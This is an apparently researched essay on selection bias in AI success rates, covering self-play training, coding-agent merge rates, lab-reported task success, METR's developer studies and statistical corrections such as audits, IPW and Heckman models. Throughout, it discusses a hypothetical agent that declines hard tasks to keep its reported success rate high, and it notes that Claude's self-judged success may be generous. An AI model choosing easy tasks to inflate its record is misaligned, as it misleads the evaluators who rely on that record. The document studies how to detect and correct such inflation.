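In every case except R-Zero, most or all of the improvement came without training the proposer. Practice on checkable tasks seems to matter more than choosing their difficulty precisely. The comparisons aren't exact, because a proposer that shares its parameters with the solver still changes when the solver learns, and the solver-only figures in the rerun come from a single run.

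Training the proposer with a reward aimed at the wrong difficulty may be worse than not training it. When Huang, Cheng and colleagues trained the proposer against the original solver instead of the current one, the final score was 63.7, below the 64.6 they got without training the proposer.

CompassPlay's reward raised the coding average to 58.4 and the mathematics average to 50.4. With three runs each, the 1.5-point gain in coding over Absolute Zero's reward is fairly clear, but the 2.7-point gain in mathematics could be due to chance. CompassPlay also had the advantage of a reference set of 32 human-written mathematics problems and about a third more computing time. With equal computing time, its lead in mathematics was less than one point.

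In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study planning problems such as scheduling. Their reward depends on whether a problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code solves it, and how its variables and constraints are connected. They report that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. The solve rate still affects the reward indirectly, because problems of medium difficulty set the target for how variables and constraints should be connected.

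### Steady solve rates and trial win rates

If the proposer keeps pace with the solver, the solve rate stays near its target however much the solver improves. Huang, Yu and colleagues' results for R-Zero show this. They took 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o's answers as the correct ones:

| Solver | Questions written for this solver | First round's questions | Outside mathematics tests |
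|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.0% | 48.0% | 42.6 |
| After one round | 53.0% | 59.0% | 48.1 |
| After two rounds | 45.0% | 57.0% | 48.4 |

The solver improved on the first round's questions and the outside tests, but it appears to have made no progress on new questions, where the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Training reward can mislead in the same way. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's accuracy reward dropped sharply whenever the proposer supplied new, harder questions.

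This resembles Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs will win about half of trials even after the law changes, because a new set of close disputes replaces the old one. In self-play, tasks once near the solver's limit become easy and stop earning reward, so the proposer writes harder ones. In both cases, the selection rule can hold the success rate steady while the thing one wants to measure changes.

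The mechanisms differ because in self-play the trainer chooses a target success rate and rewards the proposer for hitting it, whereas nobody in a lawsuit aims for a 50% win rate. Unlike legal researchers, trainers can also keep the old tasks and give them to the new solver.

A system's progress has to be measured on tasks it didn't write, because its old tasks aren't enough if many are ambiguous or repetitive. Solve rates on self-written tasks can even rank two systems in the wrong order. In Skill Self-Play, the average solve rate was 57% on tasks written with a skill and 75% on those written without one, so an equal mix would average 66%. Ordinary self-play without skills had a higher average solve rate, 70%, but its solver scored lower on the outside tests, 64.1 against 66.7 for Skill Self-Play.

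## Success rates recorded in everyday use of AI agents

In everyday use, people usually choose an AI agent's tasks, whereas in self-play the model writes its own. For example, a programmer gives an agent a bug to fix, or a researcher asks it to watch an experiment. The success rates that companies and researchers report therefore depend far more on users' choices than on models' task preferences, so they can't show that agents look for easy work.

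### Pull requests on GitHub

Programmers propose changes to projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, by opening pull requests, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular projects by August 2025. Maintainers merged 71% overall, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

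The agents' users chose the tasks. A merge rate is an observed success rate in which each opened pull request counts as an attempt, so it excludes tasks where the agent gave up or the user threw the result away before a pull request was opened. Pull requests that were still open count as failures.

Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to make software run faster.

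The mix of tasks can therefore affect an agent's overall rate, but it doesn't explain Codex's lead over Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives merge rates for each agent on each type of task. Codex had a higher rate than Copilot on every type compared, with 81% against 38% on new features, 82% against 42% on bug fixes and 92% against 61% on documentation. If Copilot had done Codex's mix of tasks at its own rate for each type, maintainers would have merged only about 43% of its pull requests.

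Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, used a smaller part of the same data. They kept the 7,156 pull requests that someone had closed, that belonged to projects with permissive licenses, and that had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. The choice of sample changes the results much more than the mix of tasks does:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, with Codex's mix of tasks | Pull requests in the smaller sample | Merged in the smaller sample |
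|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 83% | 2,002 | 78% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 64% | 569 | 75% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 59% | 139 | 72% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 54% | 2,252 | 62% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 43% | 2,194 | 68% |

In the smaller sample, the gap between Codex and Copilot shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10. Also in this sample, acceptance varies more by task type than by agent, from 55% for performance work to 84% for chores (routine maintenance).

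Most of the original gap therefore comes from the pull requests that Pinna and colleagues left out, including those that were still open and those that had no discussion. Among these, maintainers merged about 83% of Codex's and 23% of Copilot's. Rahman and colleagues found that 98% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments.

One possible reason is that some users check an agent's work in private and open a pull request only when they're satisfied. Suppose an agent produces a good change for 43 of 100 tasks. If its users discard 48 of the 57 bad ones, maintainers will receive 52 pull requests and merge 43, or 83%. If the users opened a pull request for every task, the same agent's merge rate would be 43%. The data don't include discarded work, so we can't tell how much of Codex's lead arose this way.

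The smaller sample is also skewed. It includes 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's, and changes that attract comments may be harder or more controversial than those a maintainer merges without comment.

### Gaps within one type of task

Pinna and colleagues also compared pairs of agents on one type of task at a time. Six of the 64 comparisons showed a difference that was statistically significant under a strict test, five on bug fixes and one on new features. The largest difference was on bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests and 46% of Devin's. Devin did slightly better than Codex on pull requests that add tests, at 65% to 60%, although its overall rate was 16 points lower.

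The gap on bug fixes could reflect ability, but it could also reflect difficulty, since a bug fix can be a one-line correction or a week's work. Pinna and colleagues didn't adjust for the project or for the user's expertise, and they treat all their results as observational.

Success rates can also differ between task types because the agents doing them differ. In the full sample, maintainers merged about 79% of pull requests that add tests and 64% of those that fix bugs. But Codex, which had the highest merge rate, opened 86% of the test pull requests and only 54% of the bug fixes. Maintainers merged 84% of Codex's test pull requests and 82% of its bug fixes, and they merged a larger share of Copilot's bug fixes than of its test pull requests.

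Devin was the only agent whose acceptance rate rose steadily, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. The share of its work that went to new features also grew, by almost 10 percentage points. Maintainers accept new features less often than most other types of work, so this shift should have lowered Devin's rate. Pinna and colleagues therefore think the rise may understate Devin's improvement, though they can't rule out other causes, such as users learning what to ask for.

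### Merging as a measure of success

Maintainers turn down pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected ones:

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
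| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Only about 22% of the sample failed because of a problem in the code. Some of the unanswered pull requests may have contained good work.

Merged pull requests can also be failures. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software run faster. They reran 30 of the merged changes. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. The claimed improvement also held up in 6 of the 23 rejected changes they tested. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues chose and tested them differently.

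A better predictor of acceptance was the share of other agent pull requests that the project had already merged. As that share rose, acceptance rose from 33% to 84%. Qi and colleagues found no similar difference in the tests or measurements that came with the change. An agent could therefore raise its merge rate by working for projects that merge more agent pull requests, without choosing easier tasks or writing better code.

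### Claude's success on long tasks

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, gives different models the same software tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which each model's success rate falls to 50%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 2 hours.

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for the same point in everyday use. From one week in November 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 accounted for most use, they sampled a million conversations from Anthropic's chat product and a million exchanges through its programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the task had succeeded.

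| Setting | Who chose the tasks | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | METR | 2 hours |
| Programming interface | Business customers | 3.5 hours |
| Chat product | Individual users | About 19 hours |

Appel and colleagues give two explanations for the longer times. In a conversation, users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude as it goes. Users also choose which tasks to bring, and they may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail. Anthropic's own summary, Anthropic (2026), states as fact that users bring tasks they are more confident will work.

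The chance to correct mistakes can't explain the 3.5 hours, because the data from the programming interface consist of single exchanges. Selection could explain the difference from METR's 2 hours, but the measurements also differ. METR used only software tasks, while the customers' tasks included office work, and Claude may have rated its own success too generously. For the chat product, both correction and selection could play a role, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

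The 19-hour estimate is also much less certain than the other two figures. Through the programming interface, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to around 45% on those of five hours or more, so the 50% point lies within the data. In the chat product, success fell so slowly that Appel and colleagues had to extend a straight line beyond the data to find where it would reach 50%. The chat product's averages were 67% success and about 3 hours per task. If the line passes through that point, success must fall by about 1.1 percentage points per hour to reach 50% at 19 hours. A decline of 1.5 points per hour would put the 50% point at about 14 hours, and a decline of 0.75 points would put it at about 26.

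Appel and colleagues point out that users may give a new model harder versions of the same kinds of task. Even if the model is better, its success rate could then stay the same, much as R-Zero's solve rate on new questions did.

Users' choice of tasks can also lower a success rate. Claude succeeded less often in countries where people wrote more sophisticated prompts. Appel and colleagues suggest that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks.

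### Experienced users and those who leave

Some of the variation in success comes from the users. A later report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again as judged by Claude. The difference fell to about 3 points when the report compared conversations within the same narrow type of task, so the choice of task explains some of it. Also controlling for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation brought the difference back up to 4 points.

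The rest could come from practice, but Anthropic notes that people who sign up early may differ from those who sign up later, and that people who stopped using Claude are missing from the data. Suppose half of all new users succeed 75% of the time and the other half 55%, for an average of 65%. If half of the less successful group quits within six months, the average among the remaining users rises to 68% without any of them improving.

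### Developers who withheld tasks

An experiment can have the same problem if participants choose the tasks. In early 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own software projects. It then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer when they could.

METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers relied on AI agents, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

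| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second experiment include zero, so we can't conclude from the figures alone that AI saved time. But METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing tasks and developers are the ones people expected AI to help most.

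Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it happens only after a developer has submitted a task. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the last two tasks, an experiment on the other eight will show a saving of only 10%.

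Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, and the benefit of AI would again look smaller than it was. METR says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. For example, developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

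People's habit of using AI where it helps most can therefore bias the two records in opposite directions. It raises Claude's success rate in Anthropic's data, which contain the tasks people gave to AI. It lowers the estimated benefit of AI in METR's experiment, which includes only tasks people were willing to do without AI.

METR is considering paying participants more, giving everyone fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects more of them would refuse to take part.

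### Open problems in mathematics

When OpenAI released mathematical results on October 6, 2026, it also took the unusual step of disclosing roughly how many problems its model had attempted. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes these as 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, almost all produced by one agent from a single prompt.

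The model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI picked. Because the model didn't choose the problems, it couldn't have raised this rate by avoiding hard ones. The rate is impressive for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, but it includes partial progress as well as full solutions, and a different list of open problems could give a very different rate.

Errors have so far had little effect on the total. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Even if each withdrawn manuscript had been the only one in its group, the rate would still be about 9%.

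### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured how often its agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from the company's November 2026 report, which count only tasks that the agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
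|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Grouping the tasks by length removes one kind of selection, since the rate within each group can't rise just because researchers started delegating shorter tasks. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

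Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the agents never improved. If monitoring rose from zero to 39% of the work, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%, an increase almost as large as the one reported for tasks of 2 to 4 hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an earlier report from September 2026, shows that the mix of tasks did change. Between January and August, agents' work on monitoring and technical help grew notably, which would tend to raise the success rate. But researchers also delegated more high-level and long tasks, which would tend to lower it, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger. The agents very likely improved somewhat, since OpenAI released more capable models during the year, but the size of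 the improvement is uncertain.

The denominator is also only partly known. For the September report, a program classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November report used an updated method. If it also left out uncertain cases, and they made up a fifth of all tasks, the true rate behind a reported 46% could be between 37% and 57%.

Human help also affects success rates. In the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. A success rate that included those tasks would reflect the work of both the person and the agent, as the figures for Claude's chat product do.

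None of these rates include work that researchers never gave to an agent. Anthropic has published a measure that includes such work, which The Rundown AI describes alongside OpenAI's. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure is imperfect because it weights tasks by the time they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. But staff couldn't make the share look high by giving Claude only a few easy tasks, because the total would still include the work they kept for themselves.

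## Estimating competence when tasks were self-chosen

The success rates in the last section cover tasks that someone chose to give to an agent. To estimate competence from such a rate, an evaluator must either make assumptions about the tasks the agent didn't attempt or find out how it would have done on some of them. Statisticians, economists and test designers have several methods for this, which differ mainly in how strong their assumptions are.

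### Bounds

As with trial win rates, the loosest limits come from supposing that every missing case would have failed, or that every one would have succeeded. For an agent that attempts a share *c* of the reference tasks and succeeds at a share *s* of those, they are:

***c* × *s* ≤ competence ≤ *c* × *s* + 1 − *c***

For agent B from the earlier example, *c* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.85, so its competence is between 51% and 91%. The range is as wide as the share of tasks B declined, so a longer record narrows it only if B attempts a larger share. Agent A's competence of 70% lies inside the range, so we can't tell from the bounds which agent is better. An agent that attempted 90% of the tasks and succeeded at 85% of those would have a competence of at least 76.5%, which is higher than A's.

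The upper bound on B's competence falls to 85% under the mild assumption that B would do no better on the tasks it declined than on those it attempted. This assumption seems safe for an agent that declines tasks because it expects to fail, but less safe for one that avoids tedious work it could do, or whose users keep the easy jobs for themselves.

Even these bounds require a count of the declined tasks. GitHub's records don't include one, so a merge rate alone gives no useful bound on competence.

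### Random audits

An evaluator can replace the assumption with data by making the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined. Suppose B attempts 10 of its 40 declined tasks and completes 2. The estimated success rate on declined tasks is 20%, and the estimated competence is 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 59%. The standard error is 0.4 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 5 percentage points.

An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 53% to 71% for B's competence, so ten extra attempts have cut the range from 40 points to 18. The usual interval, two standard errors either way, would run from 49% to 69%, but B's competence can't be below 53% because it has already completed 53 of the 100 tasks.

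The precision depends mainly on how many declined tasks the evaluator audits, and hardly at all on the share of declined tasks audited. If B had declined 4,000 of 10,000 tasks, auditing 100 of those would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points.

Auditing many tasks once each is better than auditing a few tasks repeatedly, because in Milletarì and Kundu's formula extra attempts at the same task don't reduce the uncertainty from sampling few tasks. Suppose half of the declined tasks are impossible for B, and B has a 40% chance of succeeding at each of the others. One attempt at each of ten tasks gives a standard error of about 5 points, while five attempts at each of two tasks give about 7.

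The calculation for B is a special case of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each result by one divided by its chance of being in the record. The 60 tasks B chose were certain to be in the record, so each counts once. Each declined task had a 10 in 40 chance, so each audited result counts four times. The estimate is (51 + 4 × 2) / 100 = 59%, as before. The method works because a task that has a one-in-four chance of appearing, and counts four times when it does, counts once on average.

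The weights are right only if every task had a known chance above zero. Without an audit, an evaluator would have to estimate the chances from information in the record, such as each task's type or length. This assumes that, among tasks that look alike in the record, the ones the agent attempted are no easier for it than the ones it declined. B's record shows two ways this approach can fail. If the record doesn't label tasks as easy or hard, all 100 look alike, and the estimate is 85%. If it does label them, there is still no hard result to weight, because B never attempted a hard task. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single lucky success can count as hundreds of tasks.

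An audit has an assumption of its own, that the agent tries as hard on a task it has to do as on one it chose. (Audits can also change which tasks an agent chooses to attempt.)

### Random assignment

Evaluators can avoid the problem by assigning tasks at random and letting nobody refuse. The public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, assigned serious criminal cases this way, so every lawyer could expect the same mix of cases. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) compared 76 of the office's lawyers on 11,866 cases. They point out that when lawyers can choose their clients, adjusting for the recorded facts of each case doesn't fully remove the selection effect. In Clark County, defendants whose lawyers were at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those whose lawyers were at the 10th.

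Luck alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between those percentiles if lawyers were equally able, each had 156 cases (the actual average), and half of all defendants went to jail or prison. Abrams and Yoon therefore compared the real spread with the spread in simulated data where all lawyers had the same ability. To test whether assignment was random, they also checked whether things a lawyer can't affect, such as defendants' ages and criminal histories, differed between lawyers by more than chance would explain.

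Similar draws allow comparisons between types of lawyer. Philadelphia randomly gave one in five poor murder defendants a public defender and the rest a court-appointed private lawyer. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that public defenders reduced their clients' conviction rate by 19%.

Random assignment fails if someone can influence it. *Manipulating Random Assignment* examines bankruptcy courts that are supposed to assign cases at random to trustees, who audit the debtor's finances. Assignment was not random in two of the three jurisdictions studied, Chicago and parts of New York, where attorneys timed their filings strategically.

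Researchers may also have to discard many cases to get a random draw. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied court-appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas. It excluded the 11% of cases in which a judge had picked the lawyer, defendants who were probably Hispanic and might have asked for a Spanish speaker, and assault charges, which some of the lawyers couldn't take. In the remaining 20,895 charges, a lawyer at the 90th percentile had a dismissal rate 6 percentage points higher than one at the 10th.

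The better lawyers in Travis County tended to be less experienced, but in Clark County, a public defender with ten years' experience reduced average time behind bars by 17% compared with one in their first year. Both results could be sound, because a random draw from one office's cases measures competence on that office's cases. The counties differ in their lawyers and the seriousness of the charges.

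### Adjusting for difficulty

Evaluators often have to compare systems that have already answered different questions. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, has this problem because not every system enters every round. Its basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

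In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. Murphy compared a new forecasting system with three others on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The new system scored 73.3 over two rounds, but two of the other systems had entered only one round.

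| Rival | Rounds entered | Score | Gap to Murphy's system, all questions | Gap on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Both | 70.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Grok | October 2025 | 70.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Foresight | November 2025 | 69.3 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Grok's gap halves because it entered the harder round, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Foresight's gap grows because it entered the easier round.

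ForecastBench also reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which allows comparisons across a whole leaderboard. Such adjustments usually treat each score as the sum of the question's difficulty, the system's skill and noise. They estimate a question's difficulty from the scores of all the systems that answered it, then subtract that estimate from each score.

Adjusting for difficulty requires other systems to have answered the hard questions. It also assumes that roughly the same questions are hard for every system. Suppose the average system gets 50% of both chemistry and history questions right, but one system gets 80% of chemistry questions right and 20% of history questions. If it answers only chemistry questions, the adjustment will put it 30 points above average, although it would score exactly average on an equal mix of both. The adjustment therefore corrects for choosing questions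 that are easy for everyone, but not for choosing questions that the system is unusually good at.

### Rankings from wins and losses

Another way to cancel out difficulty is to look only at which systems beat which others. FutureX, a forecasting leaderboard used in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026), estimates each system's strength every week from head-to-head results. A week of hard questions doesn't lower any system's rating if all the systems face the same ones.

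Opposing law firms also work on the same case, but the facts may strongly favor one side. Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn't Enough* describes a ranking of firms based on more than 60,000 case results. The ranking treats each lawsuit as a contest between the two sides' firms and adjusts for the type of case and the advantage defendants usually have. It predicted the winner about 60% of the time in tests where guessing would be right half the time. Popular rankings by reputation, size or revenue had almost no correlation with success in court.

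The ranking can predict winners without measuring skill. A firm that attracts strong cases or settles its weak ones will keep winning as long as it does so, and the ranking will predict this correctly. To treat a firm's rank as a measure of skill, we have to assume that firms' cases of the same type are equally strong on average. If that assumption is wrong, a client with a weak case might gain little by hiring the top firm. The ranking also leaves out settlements, which the paper acknowledges are part of a firm's performance.

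An earlier paper, *Performance in the Courtroom* (2020), ranked French appeal lawyers using only wins and losses. It left the area of law and the difficulty of the case for future work.

### Skipped exam questions

Test designers face the same problem when students leave questions blank. They can leave the blanks out, which gives the observed success rate, or mark them wrong, which gives the lower bound. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, note that both approaches lead to unfair comparisons between students. They instead estimate two hidden traits for each student, ability and willingness to answer:

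**log-odds of being right = α × ability − β**

**log-odds of answering = γ₁ × ability + γ₂ × willingness − δ**

The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't. Each question has its own values of the Greek letters. β measures how hard the question is to get right, and δ measures how readily students skip it. If γ₁ is zero, students who are equally willing to answer are equally likely to skip the question, whatever their ability. If γ₁ is positive, a blank is a sign of low ability. Once the model has estimated a student's ability, the first equation gives their chance of getting each skipped question right, which is an estimate of their competence.

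Bacci and Bartolucci applied this model to 1,217 applicants to an Italian economics faculty, who lost more points for a wrong answer than for a blank. The applicants skipped 9% of the verbal questions and 39% of the mathematics questions. Fixing γ₁ at zero for every question made the model fit the data much worse. γ₁ was clearly positive on 14 of the 36 questions and clearly negative on none.

The model assumes that, among students with the same two traits, those who skip a question would have been right as often as those who answered it. But students often know whether they have studied a particular topic. Suppose a student knows the answers to only 10 of 20 questions, answers those and skips the rest. Because every answer is correct, the model is likely to attribute the skips to reluctance to answer and predict that the student would have got several of those questions right. An agent that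 can tell which individual tasks it will fail breaks the assumption in the same way.

Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, relax this assumption by letting the chance of a blank depend directly on whether the student would have been right. Nobody observes the answers to skipped questions, so the data contain little information about how strong this dependence is. Guo and Xu's proof that their method converges on the right values for each question assumes that the strength is already known.

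They also separate questions a student skipped from those at the end that the student never reached. A record of an agent's work should likewise list tasks the agent skipped separately from tasks it never reached, because running out of time isn't evidence that the agent expected to fail.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a similar approach that models the choice and the result together. One equation describes whether the agent attempts a task, and another describes how well it does. Each includes an error term for everything the evaluator can't see. In the standard version, both errors follow bell curves, and their correlation, ρ, measures how much the agent's choices reflect hidden information about its chances.

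Among attempted tasks, the hidden part of performance is better than average by ρ × φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*) standard deviations, where Φ(*z*) is the attempt rate and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. If ρ is 0.5, this is 0.32 standard deviations at an attempt rate of 60% and 0.70 at 20%. The evaluator can then subtract this excess.

The hard part is estimating ρ. B attempted 60% of tasks and succeeded at 85% of those. A version of the model for pass-or-fail results fits this record equally well whether ρ is zero, 0.5 or 0.9, but its estimate of B's competence falls from 85% to 74% to 56%.

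To separate competence from selective task choice, the evaluator needs something that changes whether the agent attempts a task without changing its chance of success. For example, the evaluator could randomly vary the reward for declining. If the success rate falls sharply when a lower reward leads the agent to attempt more tasks, the agent had been declining tasks it was likely to fail. This method fails if the reward for declining also affects how hard the agent tries. Even with a good source of variation, the evaluator has to extrapolate to tasks the agent declines at every reward level, and those estimates depend on the model's assumption of normal distributions.

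### Choosing between simple and complex rules

Gill and Qiao (2026) faced this problem in a laboratory experiment at Purdue University, reported in *Choosing Complexity*. Students had 60 seconds to type 20 letters by following a rule. One simple rule was to type *x* until the computer showed an *a*, then switch to *y*, and start over after the next *a*. Its more complex counterpart was to wait for an *a*, then a *b*, then another *b* before switching. Success paid $6.50 on the simple rule and $11 on the complex one, and failure paid $1 on either. An easier pair of rules paid $5 and $9.

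In the main experiment, 307 students chose one rule from each pair. In an earlier pilot, 103 students had to do all the rules, so the pilot shows roughly what happens without selection.

| Rule | Success when students had to do it | Success when students chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pair, simple | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Easier pair, complex | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| Harder pair, simple | 75.7% | 52.6% |
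| Harder pair, complex | 43.2% | 56.3% |

In the harder pair, the simple rule's lead of more than 30 points disappeared. The students who chose the complex rule tended to score higher on a test of reasoning and, among students with the same score, to be more confident in their own results. A manager who saw only the main experiment might miss this difference, conclude that the complex rule was no harder, and tell everyone to choose it because it paid more.

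About half of the students chose the complex rule. Those who chose the simple rule succeeded at it 52.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the pilot students. If the students as a whole were otherwise like the pilot students, those who chose the complex rule would have succeeded at the simple one nearly every time, bringing the overall rate up to 75.7%. By the same reasoning, those who chose the simple rule would have succeeded at the complex one only about 30% of the time.

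Gill and Qiao estimated each student's chances on both rules by fitting a joint model with two equations for the choices and four for success. All six include the student's test score and confidence, and a hidden trait that can affect both choice and success. The model can estimate this trait because each student made two choices and had two results. Gill and Qiao predicted a student's chances in one pair from both choices and the result in the other pair, so they never used the result of a choice to judge whether that choice was wise. The hidden trait strongly affected both choice and success.

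According to the model, students chose the rule with the higher expected payment in about 75% of decisions. Every mistake was a choice of the complex rule when the simple one would have paid more on average. Gill and Qiao's July 2026 version, based on the same 307 students, put this share at about 80% and found somewhat stronger evidence that more able students chose better. The estimates therefore depend partly on modeling choices.

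The main assumption is that one hidden trait affects success on all four rules equally strongly. Gill and Qiao imposed this because a more flexible version wouldn't produce stable estimates. The assumption excludes the possibility that a student is especially good at one rule and chooses it for that reason. The model also includes no variable that affects choice but not success.

Gill and Qiao don't report whether the model reproduces the pilot's success rates, which would be the natural test. A rough calculation from their published coefficients suggests that it does for the simple rules but not for the complex ones. The model implies that about a third of students would succeed on each complex rule if everyone attempted it, compared with 51.5% and 43.2% in the pilot. If the pilot is right, the model underestimates students' chances on complex rules and therefore counts some sensible choices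 as overreaching. The pilot isn't a perfect guide, because its students had more practice and earned only $0.70 per success.

### When selected results are more informative

An evaluator who knows exactly how someone selected the results can sometimes learn more from them than from the same number of random results, whereas all the methods above treat selection as a bias to correct. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a random observation with the highest of several. It gives the example of a teacher who can pick exam questions at random or let the student choose favorites from a batch.

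Each observation is the true quality plus noise, and the effect of selection depends on how the noise is distributed. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten observations is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the evaluator can subtract this bias. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random observation, because very high values are rare and the best of ten is usually close to its average. With exponential noise, which is never negative but has a long upper tail, selection raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24 and leaves the evaluator worse off. With Gumbel noise, taking the maximum shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so selection makes no difference once the shift is subtracted. In general, for a single observation, a larger batch helps if log(−log *F*(*x*)) is concave, where *F*(*x*) is the probability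 that the noise is below *x*.

The evaluator has to know the batch size. Assuming a bell curve, an evaluator who corrects for the best of ten when the result was really the best of five will underestimate quality by 0.38 standard deviations. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the batch size tends to hurt the evaluator, although selected data can still be better than random data.

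Their theorem covers scores on a continuous scale, but selection can also help or hurt when results are pass-or-fail. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent passes 50% or 80% of its attempts, and both are equally likely beforehand. After seeing one random attempt, the evaluator's best guess is right 65% of the time. If the agent instead shows the best of ten attempts, it almost always passes in either case, and the guess is right only about 50% of the time. If the two possible pass rates are 2% and 10%, a random attempt nearly always fails, and the guess is right 54% of the time. The best of ten attempts passes 18% of the time for the weaker agent and 65% for the stronger one, so the guess is right 73% of the time.

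## Rewards and assignment rules that remove the gain from easy tasks

An evaluator who corrects agent B's success rate from 85% to 59% learns something about B, but B will keep declining hard tasks as long as its reward depends on the uncorrected rate. To change B's behavior, the evaluator has to change the reward or stop letting B choose its tasks.

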